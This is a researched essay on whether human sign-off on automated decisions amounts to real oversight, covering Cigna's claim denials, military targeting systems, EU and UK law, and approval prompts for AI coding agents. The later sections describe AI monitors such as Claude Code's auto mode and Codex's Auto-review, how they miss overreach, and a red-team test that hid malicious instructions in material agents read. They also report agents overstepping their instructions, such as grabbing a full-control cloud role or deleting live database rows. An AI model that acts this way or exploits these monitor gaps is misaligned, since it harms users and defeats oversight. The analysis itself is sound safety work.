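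In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check a language model's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the model seemed to grade badly. The workshops collected opinions and did not measure how many grading errors each approach caught.

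### Alarms that people learn to ignore

People can also be too quick to dismiss a machine's warnings. Prescribing software in hospitals and clinics alerts doctors to problems with allergies, drug interactions and doses. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these safety alerts.

A high override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, because many of the alerts may be pointless. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, therefore checked whether the overrides were justified. Clinicians had overridden 53% of about 157,000 alerts, and the researchers judged roughly half the overrides they examined to be appropriate. That share ranged from 92% for allergy alerts, which clinicians were mostly right to dismiss,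 to 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function, where overriding was usually a mistake.

Repetition alone weakens people's response to a warning, an effect called habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they viewed computer security warnings on five consecutive workdays. Their attention declined with repeated viewing and only partly recovered overnight. In a three-week field experiment, phone users also grew less likely to heed warnings about app permissions. Changing the look of the warnings slowed both declines.

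Outside the laboratory, people heed many warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They clicked through 70% of Chrome's insecure-connection warnings, which often have harmless causes.

### When people were right to overrule the machine

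The best evidence that people can catch a machine's mistakes at work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate, and a computer shows them a risk score for each report. A technical fault made the software miscalculate some of the inputs, so some scores were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out the correct scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

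The study measured mistakes against the score the tool should have shown, which may also have been a bad guide to a child's safety. It therefore shows that staff noticed faulty scores, but provides less evidence about whether they made the right decision for each family.

Other professionals have failed to benefit from good advice. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, radiologists' societies call the tendency to reject such advice "algorithmic aversion". *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 scored higher working alone. Some doctors may have dismissed correct answers, while others may have asked poor questions. *AI Consilium* describes two later trials in which doctors with AI did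 better than doctors without it, but neither trial showed that doctors with AI did better than the AI alone.

The hotline staff had some advantages over Skitka's students. They had details of the allegation and could look up records about the family, so a badly wrong score could conflict with something they already knew. Judging the report was also their main task, whereas the students had to steer an aircraft as well. Undivided attention is not enough by itself, because Dratsch's radiologists were only reading mammograms, but they had no clear fact to compare with the suggestion.

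When the woman with the agents checks her coffee order, she has a fact to compare it with. When an agent asks to run an unfamiliar command, she may have only the agent's own description to compare it with. If the agent leaves an important email out of its morning summary, she has no reason to look for it.

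## Does requiring a human signature make a decision human?

The hotline staff in Allegheny County could look up a family's records before deciding whether to follow a risk score. Many laws and military rules assume that anyone who signs off on a computer's output will make a similar check. Journalists have described three cases, one in insurance and two in war, that give reason to doubt this assumption.

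### Denying claims at Cigna

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, met this requirement. Software picked out claims that didn't match Cigna's list of accepted tests and procedures for particular illnesses, and the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," a former Cigna doctor said. Over two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

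One doctor signed 121,000 denials in those two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work, so she cannot have examined more than a small fraction of them. As far as anyone has reported, she was free to open a file, but Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared these cases. ProPublica does not describe any doctor being punished for slowness, so it is unclear what would have happened to her if she had objected.

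In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per denied claim. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. On those figures, the scheme made money only because nobody read the files, since a proper review would have cost more than the denial saved.

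Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it denied nobody care because the reviews happened after treatment. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases. He defended the list as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny. He may be right about many of them, since a test that doesn't fit the diagnosis can be a good reason to refuse payment. The reporting gives no error rate.

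Executives at Cigna knew about this delegation because they had designed it, and one of them said the legal department had approved it. Patients didn't know. They received a letter, signed by a doctor, saying their test was not "medically necessary", and could reasonably suppose that the doctor had reached that conclusion, when the real authority lay with the people who wrote the list.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

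In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants as potential bombing targets. Six intelligence officers who had worked with such systems during the war in Gaza told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

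Officers did not have to check why Lavender had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence, according to the extract of Abraham's investigation in Longreads (2024). One source said officers normally spent about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure he was male. *Lavender Unveiled* (Opinio Juris, 2024) explains that the procedure assumed a woman on the list was a mistake and a man was not. An officer could therefore catch a woman listed by mistake, but had no information that would reveal a wrongly marked man. Fortune (2024) gives Lavender's reported accuracy as 90%. If that held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

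One officer said he handled dozens of targets a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, so the officers, unlike Cigna's doctor, did not obviously lack time. The hurry seems to have come from their superiors. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* relays sources' accounts to the Guardian that, before the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, several people would discuss a target and a legal adviser would sign off on it. Afterwards, one source said, "We were constantly being pressured" to bring more targets, and commanders shouted at them. An officer who objected to a target would have been slowing those commanders down.

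Abraham also reported that the commander of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, in a 2021 book published under a pen name, had called for a machine to relieve the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. How much human review delays approval depends on how long each review takes and how many people do it. A hundred analysts working 40 hours a week could spend an hour on each of 37,000 names in a little over nine weeks, so the army would have had to wait that long or assign more people.

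In a reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. They said their directives require analysts to examine each target independently. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the army's systems.

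The IDF and the officers contradict each other about what Lavender does, but their accounts of the review may both be true, because the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Six unnamed officers cannot establish how a whole army behaved. Still, they had first-hand knowledge, and the one who called himself a stamp of approval was saying something unflattering about himself.

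The public accounts do not identify anyone who took the blame for a wrongly marked target. The IDF replied that commanders are responsible for judging whether a strike is proportionate, using the information they had beforehand and "naturally not on the basis of its results in hindsight". This standard is fair if somebody has checked the commander's information. But Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the army's digital tools, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If nobody examines the data, the officer may truthfully say he followed the procedure, and the commander may truthfully say he relied on the officer.

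### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 182. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-powered platform that helps commanders combine intelligence and select targets. With its help, the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

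The American government has not published its inquiry or officially accepted responsibility, and when reporters asked President Trump in the summer, he replied, "I don't think it was us", according to AP (2026).

Unnamed officials have told journalists much more. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Zerkalo.az's *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of that agency's reporting, says an intelligence analyst recorded changes in 2019 at the site, which the United States had originally taken for part of a naval base. Investigators reportedly found that others had missed the analyst's remarks and that the relevant intelligence systems were not connected. CNN's sources, quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said the targeting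 platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, but people ignored them for "expediency". These accounts come from different sources and agree that the intelligence was out of date.

The role of AI is in dispute. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The New York Times (2026) reports that investigators also considered whether AI models were to blame, and that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. An old database that listed a school as part of a naval base could have led to the same strike without any AI.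 Automation may have put the wrong entry forward faster or made people less inclined to question it, but the public evidence shows neither.

No one has published what the person who approved the strike saw, or for how long. The review time can't be inferred from the rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, because many officers work in parallel and planners may have prepared targets long before. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that the time operators get to review such targets is "exceedingly small", though he was speaking of these systems in general. If CNN's sources are right, the reviewers in the Minab case had an explicit warning, which Lavender's officers lacked. Heeding it would have meant delaying part of the opening attack, and it is unknown what consequences, if any, the person who asked for the delay would have faced.

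David Petraeus, a retired American general, has said he believes a human made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would not show who had real authority. A person asked to approve a strike on a naval base can refuse, but she has no reason to unless she learns that part of the base is now a school.

### Why the nearest human gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident, but this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Responsibility falls on the person closest to the failure, even if she had little control over it.

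Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, and the operators believed it was closed, partly because a light in the control room showed only whether the signal to close had been sent. Another example is a 2009 Air France flight over the Atlantic, on which ice blocked the jet's speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at an altitude where they had little practice doing so. In both cases the operators made real mistakes. Elish criticizes public accounts for dwelling on those mistakes and saying much less about the design that had made them likely.

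Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, and creates an illusion of control.

Cigna's doctors fit Elish's account in part. Nick van Terheyden, a patient whose $350 blood test Cigna refused to pay for, at first suspected that the doctor who signed the letter had been careless. She had not examined his case, but she was using a process that others had designed, and the company scored her on it. ProPublica published her name and her totals. But it also traced the system back to the executives, and the California patients who sued in July 2023 named Cigna as the defendant.

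After the Minab strike, some of the blame went to the AI system. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes further than the article's summary, which says the unreleased review reportedly cites old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm, as well as reliance on Palantir's system. An official told Egypt Independent that the failures went back years and involved several layers. AP described an "accountability vacuum". Elish's argument is based on a few well-chosen accidents and doesn't predict how often operators take the blame, and no operator has publicly taken it in this case. But whether people blame the officer who approved the target or the software that suggested it, they can easily overlook whoever decided how many people would check the intelligence and how long they would have.

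### How the law separates real review from nominal review

European law restricts decisions made without human involvement, so it has had to define what counts as a real human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

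Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018, a company can't get around the word "solely" by having an employee click on every result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. By this standard, Cigna's denials would almost certainly have been automated decisions, even though a doctor signed each one.

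In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA gave only a general answer. It argued that it only provided information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank would not know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not count as having made a decision.

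This is close to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. The Court looked past the bank's formal right to decide and asked whose output determined the result. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. This evidence has a weakness, because banks may follow the score without thinking about it, or they may consider it and usually find it sound, just as a careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. The Court had a good reason not to insist on the difference, since an applicant whose loan depends on a score needs to know how the agency calculated it either way.

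The EU's AI Act instead regulates the conditions of the review. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. When a system identifies someone from biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 adds that organisations using high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so an organisation could meet all these conditions and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

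These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of personal traits). Ministers can specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

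The British Act also changed what happens when a decision fails the test. In the EU, significant decisions that are solely automated are forbidden unless an exception applies. In Britain, they are now generally allowed if people are told about them and can obtain human intervention and contest the result, though decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records, are still restricted. This weakens protection, but it also gives companies less reason to hire people just to click "approve", because they can automate the decision openly.

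These laws would treat the three cases very unevenly. Cigna's list would probably fall outside the AI Act, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people. Article 22 makes no such distinction and would apply to a simple list as well as a neural network. The AI Act will give people who oversee hiring software in Europe a legal claim to training and a stop button, but it gives no such claim to an officer approving air strikes, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

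### Can an oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks such rules can be worse than useless. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made without a human, some required that officials remain free to overrule the algorithm, and some called for meaningful human involvement. Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, for reasons familiar from the experiments on automation bias.

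The second objection is that a promise of human oversight can lead a government to adopt a faulty algorithm it would otherwise hesitate to use. The reviewer then fails to correct the algorithm's errors, and the public is reassured by a safeguard that does not work. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. Green would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its reviewers can do the job. The public would then be able to examine the proposal and reject it.

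Even a hurried reviewer gives people someone to appeal to, which a formula does not. When a letter carries a name, the recipient knows whom to ask for reasons, and the person named is responsible for having them. The right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR rests on much the same idea.

Van Terheyden's case is a fair test of this reply. He appealed the denial of his blood test, and a second Cigna doctor upheld it because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which was what the test was meant to detect. He then went to an outside reviewer, who read his medical record and found the test justified, so he won seven months after having it. The appeal was worth having, but it succeeded because someone independent of Cigna read his file. He could have had that review even if a computer had sent the first letter. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate,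 about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood without anyone examining them.

Green's second objection also fits the case well, because the doctor's signature made a mismatch on a list look like a medical judgement. But the rule requiring a doctor's review did give regulators a standard to hold Cigna to. Maryland's insurance officials told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law. If the law had let insurers deny claims automatically, regulators would have had much less to object to.

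The reply fails completely for people on a target list, who don't know they are on it and cannot appeal afterwards. A signature can protect them only if the signer examines the target beforehand. If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender's reviewers mostly did not, while the IDF publicly defended the process mainly by citing the requirement of independent examination. That would be the kind of false reassurance Green describes. If the IDF's account is right, reviewers did examine the targets and the criticism does not apply.

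Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too sweeping, because the hotline staff in Allegheny County resisted faulty risk scores. But the demand for evidence does not depend on that claim. An army that had to show that its officers could recognise wrongly marked men would have quickly learned that checking the target's sex was not enough. Public approval of a targeting system is much harder to imagine in wartime, because an army will want to keep its methods secret.

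Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". By late November 2026, almost nine months after the strike on Minab, the Pentagon had not released its findings. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had meanwhile tightened its targeting procedures. It had also begun using more AI to verify its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

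## Do people read what AI agents ask them to approve?

Cigna's doctors and the officers who reviewed Lavender's targets approved decisions that affected other people. A programmer who uses a coding agent usually has her own files at risk, so she has more reason to read what she approves. Her clicks are also easy to count, and in 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how people supervise their agents.

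### What the prompt shows

A coding agent takes a request in plain language, such as "fix the login bug", then picks an action, carries it out and uses the result to pick the next one until the job seems done. Some actions only read files. Others edit files, download something or run a shell command, which is a line of text that can make the computer do almost anything its user could. In manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user sees the proposed action and allows or refuses it.

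Fixing a single bug can trigger dozens of approval prompts. The agent may install a missing library, run the program to reproduce the fault, edit three files and run the tests, then start again because one test fails. Whether the software asks for approval depends mainly on the type of action, so a trivial command can interrupt the user just as a dangerous one does.

The prompt usually shows the user the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 problem reports it analysed. In 80 reports, including some of those 31, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, accepting the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session.

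### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's 13.6% detection rate comes from a coding study that a research vendor ran. The 1,053 paid testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. The vendor changed only the text of the planted prompt, so approving the dangerous command caused no damage. Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers stopped 143.

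Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have caught 943 commands, six more than auto mode caught alone. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of the ones it let through. Six commands is a small number to draw conclusions from, but the result gives little reason to expect an inattentive person to catch what the software misses.

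Detection fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Turan's simulated reviewer started out perfect and got worse with fatigue, but these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue can explain only a small part of their failure. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline compares different testers, not the same people over time. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the effect of repetition is smaller than it appears.

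Programmers protecting their own work might do better than paid testers, who may have seen the prompts as an obstacle to finishing the task. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while real dangerous commands can look as innocent as "python3 setup.py". The experiment's published results also don't include a false-alarm rate, which the comparison needs because a reviewer could score 100% by refusing everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a separate test on employees' real work, so auto mode probably did not reach 89% by blocking commands indiscriminately.

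People were far more alert in an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

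The two experiments differ in almost every way that might matter. Yan's prompts described each action in everyday words, including the amount of money or the recipient. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants were not looking for something rare. The session took a couple of minutes. The overreach was also milder. Most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which is hardly a failure of attention, and about a third let the agent read private messages. People can evidently read prompts when they are few and clearly worded, but the experiment can't show which of these conditions helped most.

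Another group in Yan's experiment had help from an AI model that approved some actions itself and referred the rest to the participant. The model referred all seven cases of overreach to participants, but they blocked only 53.9% of them, which was no better than the group without help. Such a system still depends on the user to block overreach, whereas in Anthropic's auto mode the software blocks the action itself.

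### Broad rules and rejected plans

In everyday use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier Anthropic post. The rise could mean that users have become less careful or that the agent has improved.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that allowed almost any command, such as one for "python". If these percentages all refer to the same group of users, almost everyone with a standing permission had a broad one. The share with a standing permission was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore covers only requests that users had not approved in advance.

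OpenAI found the same habit among users of its coding agent, Codex. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that a sizable minority of users in OpenAI's internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python". They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with its safeguards off.

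Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, and a plan is probably unwelcome much more often than a command is dangerous, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure how much attention people pay to each. Anthropic didn't plant harmful plans, so its figures don't show how often users would catch one.

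There are still good reasons to expect users to read plans more closely than individual steps. A plan arrives before the work starts, while the user remembers what she wanted and can compare the plan with it. To judge a step, she may need to know what a script contains or which server an address belongs to. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that plans and displays of file changes give users the most information, while most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began their oversight during configuration and planning, well before any step needed approval.

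Refusing a command can also be more disruptive than rejecting a plan, because the work has already begun. The job may stall half finished, and the agent may then try to reach the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that tools let users refuse an entire approach and not just one action. It suggests that people who keep approving may do so out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than because they trust the agent more.

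### Handing the approval to software

Anthropic responded to this problem on August 14, 2026, by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On October 22 it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps on those plans the next week. Software would then also approve agents' actions for users who never write code.

Auto mode reviews only some actions. In the version Anthropic first described, the agent could read files without review, and could also make edits inside the project folder, which the user could inspect and undo later. Most other actions went to a classifier, an AI model that decided whether to block them. A quick first pass erred on the side of blocking, and a slower second pass re-examined the actions flagged by the first. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations,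 so they could not mislead it. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

The strongest argument for auto mode is that most users weren't reviewing the commands anyway. When a user approves a command without reading it, the agent that proposed it effectively decides whether it runs. Auto mode transfers some of that control to a second model used only to block commands. In the experiment, this model's block rate was the same late in a session as early on. Auto mode also sets aside very broad standing permissions, including the one for "python", which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands skip review. Inside Anthropic, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing data tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, and auto mode caught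 the mismatch.

Fewer interruptions also make longer tasks practical. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three sets of code changes to review the next morning.

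Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

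This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes, and an engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems. If many others do the same, manual sessions will have more serious accidents simply because more of those sessions involve systems where one can happen.

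The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged auto mode sessions three times as often as manual ones, serious harm would have turned up in a slightly larger share of all auto mode sessions than of all manual ones (3 × 2.4 = 7.2, against 6.3). Anthropic does not give the flagging rates. The gap held at every level of severity it tested, but either problem could also affect the lower levels.

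### What the automated check misses

Before auto mode became the default, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Attentive employees had refused some of these actions on the spot, and Anthropic found others afterwards. Auto mode let 17% of them through, or about nine. The company concluded that auto mode was much safer than having no checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode's classifier, so the current miss rate may be lower.

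In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier might treat that vague request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Under manual approval, the user can at least say what she meant. In auto mode, software infers her consent from what she said earlier, and if it infers wrongly, she sees no prompt where she could correct it.

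Anthropic writes most of the rules for blocking. It provides a fixed template for how the classifier interprets actions and authorisation, and more than twenty default rules about what to block. Users can change the default rules, add exceptions and list the systems they trust, and administrators can turn auto mode off. For example, engineers at Nuro and at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, require their agents to ask before messaging other people. But the defaults work without any setup, so a user can easily keep using the product without learning what they are.

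Whether the change is silent delegation depends on the user. The Dutch technology writer Vonk (2026) says in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that he had moved his own work to auto mode in June, so he delegated his approvals openly, knowing what the mode did and accepting the blame if it went wrong. He points out that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". Anthropic said that users who had never chosen a mode would get a notice in the product. A user who dismisses that notice as reflexively as she used to approve commands has delegated those decisions without noticing, though she may well be safer, since her own approvals were stopping very little.

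Auto mode's failures are also harder for a user to notice. A wrongly allowed action produces no prompt, and when an action is wrongly blocked, the agent often just tries another approach. At Gusto, about a tenth of sessions contained at least one block, so a user who looked could find blocked actions to judge. Nothing marks an action that the software should have blocked, so she would have to discover it from the damage.

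### OpenAI's version

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without network access. Auto-review reviews only requests to go beyond those limits. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Auto-review allowed 713 and refused seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

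Auto-review approved 99% of requests, compared with 97% for Claude Code's users. These high rates don't prove that either was rubber-stamping. OpenAI also tested Auto-review on made-up dangerous cases, and it refused 90.3% of actions in which the agent overstepped its instructions and 99.3% of those that followed malicious instructions planted by an outsider. But OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with human reviewers, so these results don't show whether it does better than a person.

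According to OpenAI's developer guide *Auto-review*, its reviewing model gets the agent's visible messages and the results of the agent's earlier actions. These give the model more context for judging a request, but also expose it to any misleading text they contain. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive this material. Anthropic had tried including it and found that the classifier did worse at spotting overstepping.

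OpenAI publishes its reviewer's rules in full. Users and their employers can rewrite them, but the employer's version takes precedence. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that one action for a single retry. The reviewer checks the retry too, and can refuse again if the rules don't let users override that kind of refusal. This protects a company from employees who approve whatever they are asked to approve, but it also means that the user's explicit approval is no longer enough for some actions.

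Anthropic hired an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack both products with malicious instructions hidden in material the agent would read. Of 720 attempts on each model, none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence about which check is better, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even without a check. The check made a much clearer difference for OpenAI's model, since 19% of attacks succeeded when it had full access and no reviewer. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

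The two companies have chosen different defaults. In May 2026, Codex still sent approval requests to users unless they changed the setting, according to *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026). Anthropic's users now have to change a setting to get the requests back.

### What experienced users do

People were already giving agents more freedom before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

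Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee agents. New users approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. On this view, oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. That is close to the test of real authority, provided users notice when they have a reason to object.

However, the interruption rate is weak evidence that they notice. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Turns without approval stops may also last longer, which leaves more time to interrupt. And people can interrupt only while the agent is working, so interrupting can't undo a mistake made in the first second, such as deleting the wrong folder.

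People also appeared to oversee complex work less. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, they were involved in an estimated 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. An AI model made these estimates from limited information, and some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic can't observe it. In Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. If users rely on those questions to know when to pay attention, the agent partly determines what they examine.

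### When people do check the work

Reading more carefully would not solve the whole problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a test in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden error in the other two. The researchers had warned everyone that the tests covered only basic functions.

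Participants found and fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. They missed it in the other 43, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

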